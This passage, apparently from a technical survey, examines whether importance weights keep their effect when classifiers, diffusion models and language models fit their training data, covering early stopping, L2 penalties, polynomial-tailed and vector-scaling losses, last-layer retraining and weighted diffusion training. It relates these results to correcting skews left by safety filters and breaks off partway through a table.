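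They also proved that a weak L2 penalty makes little difference in a wide network. If the network still gets its training loss below a small number $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of the ordinary unweighted network by at most a multiple of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, plus the same error due to finite width. The weights can have a substantial effect only if the penalty is strong enough to make the network fit its training data noticeably worse.

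The experiment with six digits showed the same thing. With a penalty of 0.1, the training loss still went to zero and all three methods produced the same model. With a penalty of 10, the loss stayed above zero and the models differed. Byrd and Lipton's partial effect would be consistent with this theorem if their penalty kept the training loss well above zero.

### What the proofs leave open

None of these theorems fully covers Byrd and Lipton's networks, which had ordinary widths and were trained with cross-entropy. Zhai and colleagues could not extend their result for classifiers to wide networks trained without a penalty, because under the logistic loss the parameters grow forever and the network eventually stops behaving like a linear model. Even for the squared loss, Zhai and colleagues acknowledge criticism that very wide networks learn in an unusual way and that results about them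 may not carry over to other networks.

Xu and colleagues proved that when nonlinear networks can separate the training data, the best network reaches the largest possible margin as an L2 penalty shrinks to zero, however the training examples are weighted. The theorem applies only to networks without bias terms, the constants that most networks add in each layer. Reaching the same margin also doesn't guarantee the same predictions. Soudry and colleagues point out that a nonlinear network can have many maximum-margin solutions, and weights could conceivably affect which one it reaches.

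The boundary a classifier learns also depends on the training algorithm. In a small test by Soudry and colleagues, the popular algorithm Adam separated the data but did not approach the same maximum-margin boundary as gradient descent. Byrd and Lipton still saw the weights lose their effect under Adam. For realistic networks, then, the evidence that weights lose their effect is mainly experimental, and the theorems provide a plausible explanation.

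All the theorems about a model's final state also assume that training continues indefinitely. Developers have a reason to keep training after the model fits its data. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, and its error on new images fell from 12.4% at epoch 50 to 9.1% at epoch 400 and 8.9% at the end. But most of the improvement came by epoch 400, when the network was still making a few training errors. Zhao and Thrampoulidis describe the overall pattern as a benefit early in training and no change in the final phase, which is why stopping early is one of the proposed remedies.

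### Can a very flexible model still need weights?

Gogolashvili and colleagues give a different reason for doubt in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation*. They observe that most studies in which flexible models did well without weights looked at well-specified models, and Shimodaira had already found that such models don't need weights. But flexible models can also be misspecified. For example, a model that can produce any smooth curve cannot exactly reproduce a relation with a sudden jump.

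They studied kernel ridge regression, a method that fits flexible curves with a penalty on complexity. Depending on the settings, it can behave like a simple linear model or a very wide neural network. As the dataset grows, the fitted curve approaches the best available approximation to the true relation. As with Shimodaira's simpler models, that approximation depends on the weights only if the model is misspecified.

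This is consistent with Zhai and colleagues' result, because the two results involve different limits. Gogolashvili and colleagues let the dataset grow and use a penalty, which leaves some training error for the weights to act on, while Zhai and colleagues keep the dataset fixed and train until no error remains. Zhai and colleagues' theorem requires no assumption about the true relation, so it would hold even if that relation had a jump that the model could never reproduce. Misspecification therefore helps weights work only if the model also leaves some error on its training data.

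Gogolashvili and colleagues, like Ge and colleagues, accept that extra capacity reduces the need for weights, but their analysis concerns covariate shift. Giving cats and dogs different weights corrects for target shift, in which the frequency of each output changes but the distribution of inputs for each output stays the same. *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* (2022) compares the two cases in simulations with simple polynomial curves. Under covariate shift, a well-specified curve did as well without weights as with them. Under target shift, leaving out the weights increased the error whether or not the curve was well specified. A cubic curve has only four coefficients and cannot pass through a large set of noisy points, so fitting these models still meant trading some errors against others. There was also a reason for weights to affect Byrd and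 Lipton's networks with flipped labels, but those networks had no training errors left.

Experiments on tabular data suggest how much weights matter for flexible models in ordinary use. Amoukou and colleagues adapted boosted decision trees, a flexible and widely used model, to 292 artificial covariate shifts. They had tuned the models for accuracy, which is closer to normal practice than training indefinitely. On the most harmful shifts, continuing to train with their weights improved performance on the target data by an average of 24.5%, compared with 24.2% for equal weights. When the label proportions also shifted, the improvements on the most harmful shifts were 6.2% with their weights and 4.2% with equal weights. When they repeated the test with a linear model too simple for the data, training with equal weights barely helped or made the model worse on harmful shifts, while all the weighting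 methods they tried improved it substantially.

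## What makes weights work again in such classifiers?

Weights regain a lasting effect if the developer keeps the classifier from fitting its training data completely, for example by stopping training early, penalizing large parameters or retraining only the last layer. Special loss functions can also restore the effect, by changing the loss so that a perfect fit no longer cancels the weights. In one direct comparison, stopping early with the usual loss did about as well as using a loss designed to preserve the weights. The experiments behind these remedies did not use data skewed by a safety filter.

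### Stopping early

Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a small network to recognize four handwritten digits, two with 100 training images each and two with only 10. During training, they tracked which digits the network still confused.

Without weights, the network learned the distinctions one after another. It could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, the common digits from the rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits apart only by step 183. With weights inversely proportional to the class sizes, it had learned all three by about step 70. Accuracy on new images of the rare digits also rose much earlier. The weights sped up learning in every combination of digits the researchers tried, but how much they helped depended on which digits were rare, since 0 and 1 are easier to tell apart than 2 and 3.

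To explain this, Zhao and Thrampoulidis analysed a simplified network whose internal description of each training image can take any value, so the content of the images has no effect. The network is trained with the squared loss and weights inversely proportional to the square root of the class sizes. The time it takes to learn a distinction depends on how many examples bear on that distinction. The table compares the times in the experiment with those calculated from their formulas. In each column, the time of the fastest distinction is set to 1.

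| Distinction | Step in the experiment, no weights | Predicted time, no weights | Predicted time, with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the common digits | 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Common from rare | 150 | 1.35 | 1.13 |
| Between the rare digits | 183 | 3.16 | 1.00 |

The theory predicts the order correctly but not the timing, since the second distinction took almost four times as long to learn as the first in the experiment. More generally, if common classes have $R$ times as many examples as rare ones, the theory predicts that without weights the slowest distinction takes $\sqrt{R}$ times as long to learn as the fastest, but with weights it takes at most about 1.41 times as long, however large $R$ is.

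Both versions of the simplified network end up at the same solution, so the weights only give the rare classes a head start. To benefit from it, a developer has to stop training before the other classes catch up, and may miss the gains in accuracy on new images that longer training can bring. But many developers already stop early for other reasons, as they usually do with BERT.

### Penalizing large parameters

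An L2 penalty stops the parameters from growing forever, so the training loss stays above zero and the weights still have errors to trade off. The earlier example with one dog and one cat shows how much depends on the penalty's strength. The cat has eight times the dog's weight, and the classifier's scores on the dog and the cat are $a$ and $b$. Suppose the developer adds a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}(a^2+b^2)$ to the exponential loss. Training then settles where

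$$e^{-a} = \lambda a, \qquad 8e^{-b} = \lambda b$$

| Penalty strength λ | $b \div a$ | Weighted training loss, excluding the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.08 |
| 0.0001 | 1.3 | 0.002 |

Depending on the penalty, a weight of 8 can produce any ratio between 1 and 8. Even if 8 is exactly the right importance weight, the developer still has to try several penalties and compare the results on held-out data. The last column illustrates the theorem by Zhai and colleagues that, with a weak penalty, the weight has little effect once the training loss is close to zero.

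Holstege and colleagues made the strength of a penalty matter less by tuning the weights along with the model. They train a model with initial weights, measure its loss on validation data weighted to match the target, adjust the weights to reduce that loss, and train again. They tested this on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the species, using a penalty on the absolute sizes of the parameters. Accuracy varied less with the penalty's strength when they tuned the weights than when they used the standard ones.

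### A loss that shrinks more slowly

Wang and colleagues keep training until the classifier fits every example, but use a loss that shrinks more slowly as the score grows. When the score $m$ is above some threshold, their polynomial-tailed loss can be as simple as $1/m^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is a positive number the developer chooses. Below the threshold, they use an ordinary loss.

With the exponential loss, a weight $w$ only subtracts a fixed amount from the score. With the polynomial tail, it divides the score instead:

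$$\frac{w}{m^{\alpha}} = \frac{1}{\left(m / w^{1/\alpha}\right)^{\alpha}}$$

Dividing by a fixed number matters just as much for a score of 1,000 as for a score of 10.

In the example with one dog and one cat, the loss for $\alpha = 1$ is $1/a + 8/b$. Wang and colleagues proved that the parameters still grow forever, but that their direction approaches the one that minimizes this sum for parameters of a fixed length. Writing $a = \cos\varphi$ and $b = \sin\varphi$ and setting the derivative to zero gives

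$$\frac{\sin\varphi}{\cos^2\varphi} = \frac{8\cos\varphi}{\sin^2\varphi}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \tan\varphi = 8^{1/3} = 2$$

The ratio $b \div a$ therefore approaches 2, whereas with the exponential loss it approaches 1. With the exponential loss, the classifier eventually changed its label for the new input (3, −2) from cat to dog. Now the label stays cat however long training continues.

Because the ratio of scores is only the cube root of the weight, a large correction needs a very large weight. Wang and colleagues proved that if one class has $\tau$ times as many training examples as the other, a suitable weight for the rare class is between half and twice $\tau^3$. The importance weight for equally common classes would be just $\tau$. The example of photographs with a shared part and an individual part suggests why the weight must be so much larger. When the individual parts are much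 larger than the shared ones, the score of a new dog is roughly proportional to the number of training dogs times their scores. With a tenth as many dogs as cats, the training dogs need scores ten times as high as the cats', which takes a weight of 1,000. The skews that safety filters seem to leave would need much smaller weights. If the rule carried over, the weight of 1.5 for C4's pages in African American English would become about 3.4.

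The proof covers linear classifiers in the same setting as their result for the maximum-margin classifier. With the cubed weight, the error on a balanced test set is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{c\,n\,\lVert\mu\rVert^4}{\tau\,d}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $d$ the number of features, $\lVert\mu\rVert$ the distance of each class's centre from the origin and $c$ a constant. In some settings this bound shrinks to zero as $n$ and $d$ grow, while the imbalance is severe enough to keep the maximum-margin classifier's error at 1/8 or more.

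Wang and colleagues also tested the loss on neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover. One network learned to tell cats from dogs using about 4,000 images of cats and 400 of dogs. Another learned hair colour from 3,255 celebrity photographs in four groups, the smallest with 33 photographs. Both test sets were balanced. The researchers compared ordinary importance weights with weights raised to a power. They used powers of 1.5 for the pets and 2 for the faces because larger powers made training unstable. For early stopping, they chose the version of the network with the highest weighted accuracy on validation data. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs, in percent.

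| Weights and training | Pets, cross-entropy | Pets, polynomial tail | Faces, cross-entropy | Faces, polynomial tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights, full training | 60.5 | 56.4 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| Ordinary weights, full training | 57.8 | 60.4 | 79.3 | 80.7 |
| Raised weights, full training | 57.4 | 63.0 | 78.7 | 82.7 |
| Ordinary weights, early stopping | 62.5 | 63.4 | 84.9 | 84.0 |
| Raised weights, early stopping | 61.2 | 63.5 | 85.1 | 85.9 |

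With full training, weights improved the results only for the polynomial-tailed loss. But without weights, that loss did worse than cross-entropy, so switching to it from plain cross-entropy and adding raised weights gained only 2.5 points on pets and 3.1 on faces. Keeping cross-entropy, adding ordinary weights and stopping early gained 2.0 and 5.3 points. On this evidence, a developer who can stop early has little reason to change the loss.

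### Adjusting the scores

Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, combine several adjustments in what they call the vector-scaling loss. For an example of class $y$ with score $m$, the two-class version is

$$\omega_y \log\!\left(1 + e^{\iota_y}\,e^{-\Delta_y m}\right)$$

Here $\omega_y$ is an ordinary weight, $\iota_y$ is an offset, and $\Delta_y$ is a factor that multiplies the score. Kini and colleagues proved that when a linear classifier can separate the training data, the weights and offsets stop mattering as the parameters grow, but the factors still set the ratio of the two classes' distances from the final boundary. Halving a class's factor doubles its distance from the boundary relative to the other class.

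Early in training, the factor favours the dog, because when all scores are zero, halving the cat's factor has the same effect on the next step as halving its weight. An offset can correct this. The table shows the ratio $b \div a$ in the example with one dog and one cat. The weight is 8, the factor is 1/2 and the offset is ln 4, all applied to the cat. The two versions with a factor use the exponential loss. The scores start at 1 for the polynomial tail and at 0 for the others.

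| Training time | Weight, exponential loss | Weight, polynomial tail | Factor only | Factor and offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.84 | 0.64 | 2 |
| 100 | 1.45 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 1.23 | 2.00 | 1.70 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 2 |
| *Limit* | *1* | *2* | *2* | *2* |

On real images, offsets did better than the theorem might suggest. In one of Kini and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, five of the ten classes had a hundredth as many training images as the other five. Accuracy on balanced data was 62.7% with plain cross-entropy, 67.3% with weights, 73.3% with factors, 78.2% with offsets and 79.1% with factors and offsets together. The offsets probably mattered because training stopped well short of the limit. In a related experiment, a network with factors alone had fitted only about 93% of its training images after 200 epochs. The accuracies on balanced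 data may also be too high, because the researchers chose the best factors and offsets on the same test set they used to report the results.

The settings were not tuned for Waterbirds, where only 1.2% of the training images showed waterbirds on land. After 300 epochs, worst-group accuracy was 68.1% with plain cross-entropy, 70.1% with offsets, 75.4% with factors and 76.7% with both. This order would be expected if the effect of offsets fades during training but the effect of factors lasts.

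The comparison by Wang and colleagues suggests that tuning matters at least as much as the choice of loss. On the pet data, the vector-scaling loss scored 58.6% with settings from roughly the published range and 69.3% after a wider search. The polynomial-tailed loss, also tuned, scored 67.3%. On the face data, the two losses had almost the same average accuracy, and both raised worst-group accuracy from 43.1% to just over 50%. Dropping photographs from the larger groups raised it to 72.1%.

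A developer can also leave training unchanged and shift the boundary afterwards, when further training can't undo the shift. In the example with 250 cats and 5 dogs, new cats scored 0.71 and new dogs 0.05. Adding 0.33 to every photograph's score for "dog" moves the boundary towards the cats and gives both species a score of 0.38. All the training photographs stay on the correct side.

*An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (Mor and Carmon, 2025) compares this shift with a loss that sets a different margin for each class. It uses a mathematical model of data with many features, in which some classes can be easier to recognize than others. If all classes are equally easy, the best margins are inversely proportional to class size, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' cubed weight, and a well-set shift does at least as well as these margins. If the rare classes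 are easier, the margins can do better. The predictions held up only partly when Mor and Carmon fine-tuned CLIP on imbalanced images.

They also point out that factors don't change the final boundary if a network gives each of two classes its own score and each score has its own factor. This may be why factors alone did no better than plain cross-entropy when Wang and colleagues tried them on cats and dogs.

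### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a typical classification network is a linear classifier. Its inputs are features, numbers that the earlier layers compute from an image or text. A developer can train the whole network normally, freeze the earlier layers and retrain the last one on held-out examples. If the last layer has few useful features relative to the number of held-out examples, it usually can't fit every example, so the weights again affect what it learns.

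Stromberg and colleagues worked out the best weight for this situation, using the squared loss and two classes with bell-shaped distributions. Their aim was to minimize the error on whichever class does worse. With $n_{\text{common}}$ and $n_{\text{rare}}$ retraining examples and $d$ features, their formula for the rare class's weight simplifies to

$$\frac{2n_{\text{common}} - d}{2n_{\text{rare}} - d}$$

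With 250 cats, 125 dogs and 75 features, the weight for dogs is 425 ÷ 175, or about 2.4, instead of the usual 2. The fewer examples per feature, the larger the weight has to be. Once the number of features reaches twice the number of rare examples, no weight can equalize the two error rates. With five dogs, the last layer could therefore use at most nine features.

The researchers tested the formula on photographs of celebrities, 21% of whom had straight hair, and on trucks and aeroplanes in a ratio of about ten to one. They counted only the combinations of features that captured 99% of the variation, three for the faces and two for the vehicles. For 20 retraining photographs of faces, the formula gives a weight of about 5.3 instead of 3.8, and the larger weight did much better on the worse class. The formula's weight was not always exactly the best, but the formula correctly predicted that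 smaller retraining sets need larger weights.

Holstege and colleagues recommend the opposite for small datasets, because their formula keeps the weights closer to equal than importance weights. The recommendations differ because the papers have different goals. Stromberg and colleagues focus on the worse class, while Holstege and colleagues minimize the average loss over the target. That average becomes less reliable when a few examples are heavily weighted. Holstege and colleagues retrained the last layer with five existing methods on three datasets, using both standard and tuned weights. Tuned weights significantly improved the measure they were tuned for in 12 of the 15 cases. Most gains were below one percentage point, but the largest was 5.6 points.

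Retraining the last layer doesn't help much by itself. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why it had improved worst-group accuracy even when the held-out data came from the same skewed source as the training data. They found no improvement when the held-out data had the same group proportions as the training data. The gains came mainly from better group balance, which some methods achieve indirectly. Automatic feature reweighting, for example, gives more weight to examples on which the original network did badly, and these often belong to rare groups.

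The approach also works only if the frozen layers have already learned useful features for the rare group. If a filter removed nearly all of a dialect, those layers might not have learned them.

### Labels, validation data and filtered data

The remedies differ in how well they suit weights like OpenAI's, which varied from image to image and required no group labels.

| Remedy | Can use a separate weight for each example? | What else the developer needs |
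|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Yes | Validation data to decide when to stop |
| L2 penalty | Yes | Validation data to choose its strength |
| Polynomial-tailed loss | Yes | Validation data to choose $\alpha$ and the power of the weights |
| Vector-scaling loss | Yes, but the lasting correction comes from the factors | A class or group label for every training example |
| Shift after training | No, one shift per class | Class sizes, and validation data to set the shift |
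| Last-layer retraining | Yes | Held-out data, with group labels in the version that balances groups exactly |

The validation data do not have to be balanced. Wang and colleagues, for example, weighted the validation accuracy to match their target. But validation data that passed through the same filter as the training data also lack the removed items. If people have labelled a sample of the removed items, the developer could add the harmless ones to the validation data or use them as held-out data to retrain the last layer.

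None of these studies tested its remedy on a model trained on the output of a safety filter. The closest experiment used one of Hill and colleagues' datasets, online comments labelled as toxic or not, in which toxicity is correlated with mentions of race, gender or religion. But it tested the remedy on a classifier like the ones used as filters.

The digit and CIFAR-10 experiments also differ from filtering in how the imbalance arose. The researchers used fewer images of some classes, and the images they kept were presumably typical of their class. They also studied imbalances from 10:1 to 100:1, much larger than the ratios of up to about 2:1 measured for safety filters. The remedies might therefore be strong enough for the weights that filtered data need, but they can't make the items that survive filtering more typical.

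## Do weights lose their effect in generative models too?

Weights don't lose their effect in generative models in the same way as in classifiers. A classifier can get every training photograph right at once, so the weights no longer affect which ones it gets right. A generator has to divide a fixed amount of probability among its training examples, so giving more to one means giving less to another. Even a generator that has memorized its whole training set should produce each example in proportion to its weight. But if the generator responds to prompts and each prompt occurs only once in the training data, the weights can still lose their effect.

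Large language models usually memorize far too little of their training text for example weights to lose their effect in pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. The risk is more realistic in fine-tuning, where a model may go over a small dataset dozens of times. Few experiments have tested reweighting in generative models directly, and their results are mixed.

### Dividing up probability

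Take the 250 cat and 125 dog photographs that survived the filter, and suppose a generator is flexible enough to give photograph $i$ any probability $p_i$. Weighted training minimizes

$$-\sum_i w_i \log p_i \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i p_i = 1$$

Moving a tiny amount of probability to photograph $i$ lowers the loss in proportion to $w_i/p_i$. At the minimum, this ratio must be the same for every photograph, because otherwise moving some probability from one to another would lower the loss further. Therefore

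$$p_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

With the earlier weights of 0.75 and 1.5, each cat photograph gets a probability of 0.2% and each dog photograph 0.4%. This generator only produces copies of its training photographs, yet half of its outputs show dogs, compared with a third under equal weights.

A generative model's loss can't reach zero, because that would require every photograph to have a probability of 1. A classifier doesn't face this limit, because it has a separate 100% to divide between "cat" and "dog" for each photograph and can assign all of it to the right label every time.

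Choi and colleagues wrote their weighted loss in a general form that covers generators trained this way, but they tested it only on generative adversarial networks.

### A diffusion model that has memorized its images

Diffusion models such as GLIDE and DALL·E 2 learn to remove random noise that developers add to their training images. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps.

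Let $m(y)$ be the network's guess at the original behind a noisy image $y$. At noise level $\sigma$, the weighted loss is

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}_z\big\lVert m(x_i+\sigma z)-x_i\big\rVert^2$$

where $z$ is random noise from a bell curve. Write $\varphi_\sigma(y-x_i)$ for the density with which noise turns the training image $x_i$ into $y$. For any one noisy image $y$, the best guess minimizes $\sum_i w_i\,\varphi_\sigma(y-x_i)\lVert m(y)-x_i\rVert^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

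$$m(y)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\varphi_\sigma(y-x_i)\,x_i}{\sum_j w_j\,\varphi_\sigma(y-x_j)}$$

*Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) describes the solution for equal weights, where the best guess is an average of the training images and each image counts according to how likely it is to have produced $y$. With unequal weights, each image's term is also multiplied by its weight. A dataset that contained each image in proportion to its weight would lead to the same formula, so a model that followed the formula perfectly would reproduce the training images in those proportions.

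The weights matter most when there is a lot of noise. Suppose each image has a single pixel, the only cat has the value −1, the only dog has the value 1, and the dog has twice the cat's weight. The table shows how much the dog contributes to the best guess when the noisy value is −0.5, which is closer to the cat's value.

| Noise level σ | Dog's share with equal weights (%) | Dog's share with double weight (%) |
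|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47 | 64 |
| 1 | 27 | 42 |
| 0.3 | 0.0015 | 0.003 |

At low noise, the nearest training image determines nearly all of the model's prediction, whatever the weights are. But generation starts at high noise, where the noisy image could have come from many training images, and the weights affect which of them the model moves towards.

Useful generators don't reach this perfect solution. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025) points out that this solution only replicates training images, so a diffusion model can produce original images only if it doesn't optimize its loss perfectly. In experiments with artificial data, *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that memorization increased with network size and decreased with training set size.

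Weights affect a very simple generator, because it cannot fit its data, and they also affect one that has memorized all of its data. A practical generator lies between these two, so weights probably affect it too, but the argument above doesn't prove this.

### When a caption occurs only once

Most image generators take a caption as input, which gives them a separate 100% to divide for each caption. For a caption $c$ in the training data, the best unrestricted model gives picture $x$ the probability

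$$p(x\mid c)=\frac{\text{total weight of examples with picture } x \text{ and caption } c}{\text{total weight of examples with caption } c}$$

Only the relative weights of pictures with the same caption matter. Suppose ten training pictures have the exact caption "a ceo", and eight show men and two show women. If each picture of a woman gets four times the weight of each picture of a man, the fitted model will produce equal numbers of men and women for that prompt.

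Now suppose that each picture has its own caption, such as "our CEO opens the Leeds office". The formula becomes $w_i/w_i = 1$ for every picture, and the weight also cancels from the best denoiser. The model can fit all ten pictures perfectly whatever the weights are. When a user later types "a ceo", the picture the model generates depends on how it generalizes from similar captions, and the weights no longer control that. This is the same problem as with the cat and dog classifiers.

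Real generators probably fall between these cases. Many captions are unique, but a model that hasn't memorized them has to treat similar captions alike, so their pictures still compete for probability. This competition weakens as the model fits each caption-picture pair more closely.

If a weight depends only on the caption, all pictures with that caption have the same weight, and the weight cancels out of the formula even if the caption is common. OpenAI's weights depended on the picture, so they could in principle change how many women the model produced for a given prompt.

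### Weighted diffusion models

In *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models from Biased Dataset*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2024) tested weights on diffusion models in the setting that Choi and colleagues had used, with a large skewed collection of images and a small reference collection. They measured the Fréchet Inception Distance between the generated images and the full unbiased dataset, where lower is better.

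| Skewed collection | Reference size (% of skewed collection) | Reference images only | Both, equal weights | Both, ordinary weights | Both, time-dependent weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unequal classes | 5 | 16.47 | 12.99 | 15.79 | 11.51 |
| CIFAR-10, unequal classes | 50 | 5.19 | 7.35 | 4.28 | 4.06 |
| Faces, 80% women | 1.25 | 12.69 | 7.29 | 11.30 | 7.10 |
| Faces, 80% women | 12.5 | 6.22 | 4.88 | 5.50 | 4.49 |

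With a large reference collection for CIFAR-10, ordinary importance weights clearly improved on equal weights. In the other three rows, they made the results worse. Kim and colleagues attribute this to errors in the weights rather than to weighting itself. The classifier that estimated the weights was overconfident about which collection each image came from. In the table's last experiment, it gave more than 75% of the images in the skewed collection weights below 0.01, so the generator learned almost nothing from them.

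Their remedy is to estimate the density ratio on noisy images, separately for each noise level. Noise makes the two collections more alike, so the classifier is less likely to be overconfident. In a test with two-dimensional points, where they knew the true ratio, the total error across noise levels was 39.1% of the error from using the ratio for clean points throughout.

A weight for a noisy image isn't enough by itself, so the method also changes what the network should learn. A diffusion model can equally well learn the score, the direction in which the density of noisy images rises fastest. If $x_t$ is the noisy version of image $x_0$ and $w^t$ is the density ratio at that noise level, the new loss is

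$$w^t(x_t)\,\big\lVert s(x_t,t)-\nabla\log p(x_t\mid x_0)-\nabla\log w^t(x_t)\big\rVert^2$$

where $s$ is the network's output. The last term is a correction that steers the network away from the skewed distribution and towards the reference distribution. Kim and colleagues proved that, with exact ratios, the best solution is the score of the reference distribution.

On CIFAR-10 with the 5% reference collection, the distance was 12.99 with neither the weights nor the correction, 13.27 with only the weights, 11.62 with only the correction and 11.51 with both. The argument about captions explains why the weights did so little. $w^t$ depends only on the noisy image, which is the network's input, so it cancels from the best solution. The correction doesn't cancel, because it changes the answer the network should give. Ordinary weights don't cancel either, because they depend on the original image,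 and several originals could have produced the same noisy image.

The method also changed the balance of groups in photographs from CelebA. The target was an equal share for each of the four groups.

| Training method | Women, other hair (%) | Men, other hair (%) | Women, black hair (%) | Men, black hair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Skewed collection* | *46.5* | *29.6* | *11.5* | *12.4* |
| Equal weights | 42.8 | 30.0 | 13.0 | 14.2 |
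| Ordinary weights | 34.6 | 29.7 | 17.1 | 18.6 |
| Time-dependent weights | 31.0 | 27.8 | 20.1 | 21.1 |

Some of this improvement may come from the reference images themselves, because the model with equal weights did not use them in this experiment.

The method would be risky for a developer who used the unfiltered data as the reference. After a hard filter, the exact weights for images without added noise are the same for every image kept. But noise blurs the line between kept and removed images, so the correction would push the model towards the removed images and, with perfect estimates, teach it to generate them.

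Weights have also affected CLIP, which matches pictures with captions instead of generating pictures. Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, used an existing CLIP model to measure how well each training picture matched a prompt such as "A photo of pets". They gave closer matches more weight and trained a new CLIP model from scratch. After four to six epochs, it classified pets 2 to 8 percentage points more accurately than a model trained without the weights.

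CLIP's training resembles classification, because each picture has one right caption among those it is compared with. The weights could therefore lose their effect if training continued until the model made no mistakes, and an advantage after six epochs doesn't rule that out. The researchers also had to make the weights less extreme to keep the loss from growing too large for the computer's number format. A difference of 0.1 in similarity multiplied a picture's weight by 2.7, when the original scale would have multiplied it by about 22,000.

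### Predicting the next word

For a language model, the text so far works like the caption, and the next token works like the picture. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models*, groups the training examples by context, meaning the text that comes before the token. If context $j$ makes up a share $\hat\pi_j$ of the examples and token $z$ follows it with frequency $\hat p_{j,z}$, the average loss is

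$$-\sum_j \hat\pi_j \sum_z \hat p_{j,z}\,\log q(z\mid j)$$

where $q$ is the model's prediction. The loss is lowest when $q$ matches the frequencies. It still isn't zero at that point if some contexts have several continuations. Thrampoulidis gives the example "She is excellent at her role as a", which "doctor", "lawyer", "reviewer" or "mother" might follow.

With weights, each frequency becomes a share of the context's total weight. Suppose the training data are three documents: "he is tall", "he is running" and "he running". The third has a feature of African American English. With equal weights, a perfectly fitted model continues "he" with "running" a third of the time. Doubling the third document's weight raises this to half. But if a user has already typed "he running", the model ends the sentence there with either weighting, because only one document begins that way.

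Thrampoulidis analyzed gradient descent on a linear model that receives a fixed numerical description of each context and has enough capacity to fit the data. For two tokens that both follow a context, the difference between their scores converges to the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies. For tokens that never follow it, the scores keep falling relative to the others, in a maximum-margin direction.

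A weight of 2 on one continuation would therefore permanently shift the first difference by ln 2, or about 0.69. It would not change the maximum-margin direction, which depends only on which tokens follow which contexts. This resembles Xu, Ye and Ruan's result for classifiers whose training data no flat boundary can separate.

Thrampoulidis considers it improbable that every context in real text would have only one continuation. Short contexts often have several, but modern models read thousands of words at a time, and most passages longer than a few sentences occur only once unless they are quotations or standard notices. In a language model that had fitted all its training text, weights would therefore mainly affect how documents begin.

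### How closely language models fit their training text

In ordinary pretraining, models don't come close to fitting all their text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity by training models on random strings. Such strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites lower estimates from another method, of 2 bits per parameter for facts a model sees 1,000 times in training and 1 bit per parameter for facts it sees 100 times.

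Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store 3.6 gigabytes, or about 0.002 bits per token. Even after tenfold compression, only about 0.5% of the text would fit. The model may still memorize some passages, especially ones that occur many times. But it would still make plenty of errors on most documents, and weights can trade those errors off against each other.

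A single pass also helps because the model trains on each document only once. It can't already have fitted that document, so the document's weight affects how much the model adjusts.

Training on each text only once may become less common. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by 3% while the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, likewise expect developers to train on the same text several times.

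Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that a token in the second pass over the same text was worth 87% to 102% as much as a new one. A repeated token would be worth little if the model had already fitted the text after one pass. The value falls with further repetition, and it falls sooner for larger models trained on the same amount of text. With a billion tokens, the best number of passes was about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters and 4 for one with 2 billion.

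Beyond that point, more passes make the model worse on new text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) trained a model for 100 epochs on much less text than its size called for. Its loss on new text was lowest at epoch 16, then rose for the rest of training as the model memorized the training text. A developer who watched this loss would probably stop before the model had fitted all of that text, so weights would keep some of their effect.

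The experiments in *Pre-training under infinite compute* come closer to interpolation. One model had 300 million parameters and was trained on only 200 million tokens of text, which gives it a capacity of about 5.4 bits per token. That is roughly enough to store everything it couldn't predict, since the researchers estimate that even a very large model trained on this text would have a loss of 3.43, or about 4.9 bits, per token of new text.

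For a single model, the researchers got the best results by limiting training to between 8 and 16 epochs and greatly increasing weight decay, to about 30 times the usual setting for the largest models. Weight decay shrinks the parameters a little at every step, much like an L2 penalty. In classifiers, early stopping and an L2 penalty both helped preserve the effect of importance weights, so developers who train a single model repeatedly on scarce text may preserve that effect without intending to. But the researchers did better still by averaging the predictions of several models. When they averaged many, the results were best if each model trained for more epochs with less weight decay, which made it fit its training text more closely.

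Fine-tuning can make a generative model fit its training data completely. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo3-7B on worked solutions to problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects. They kept the number of training steps at 51,200 and varied how many different examples the model saw. The test score is an average over two mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions.

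| Epochs | Different examples | Training tokens predicted correctly (%) | Test score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7 | 17.2 |
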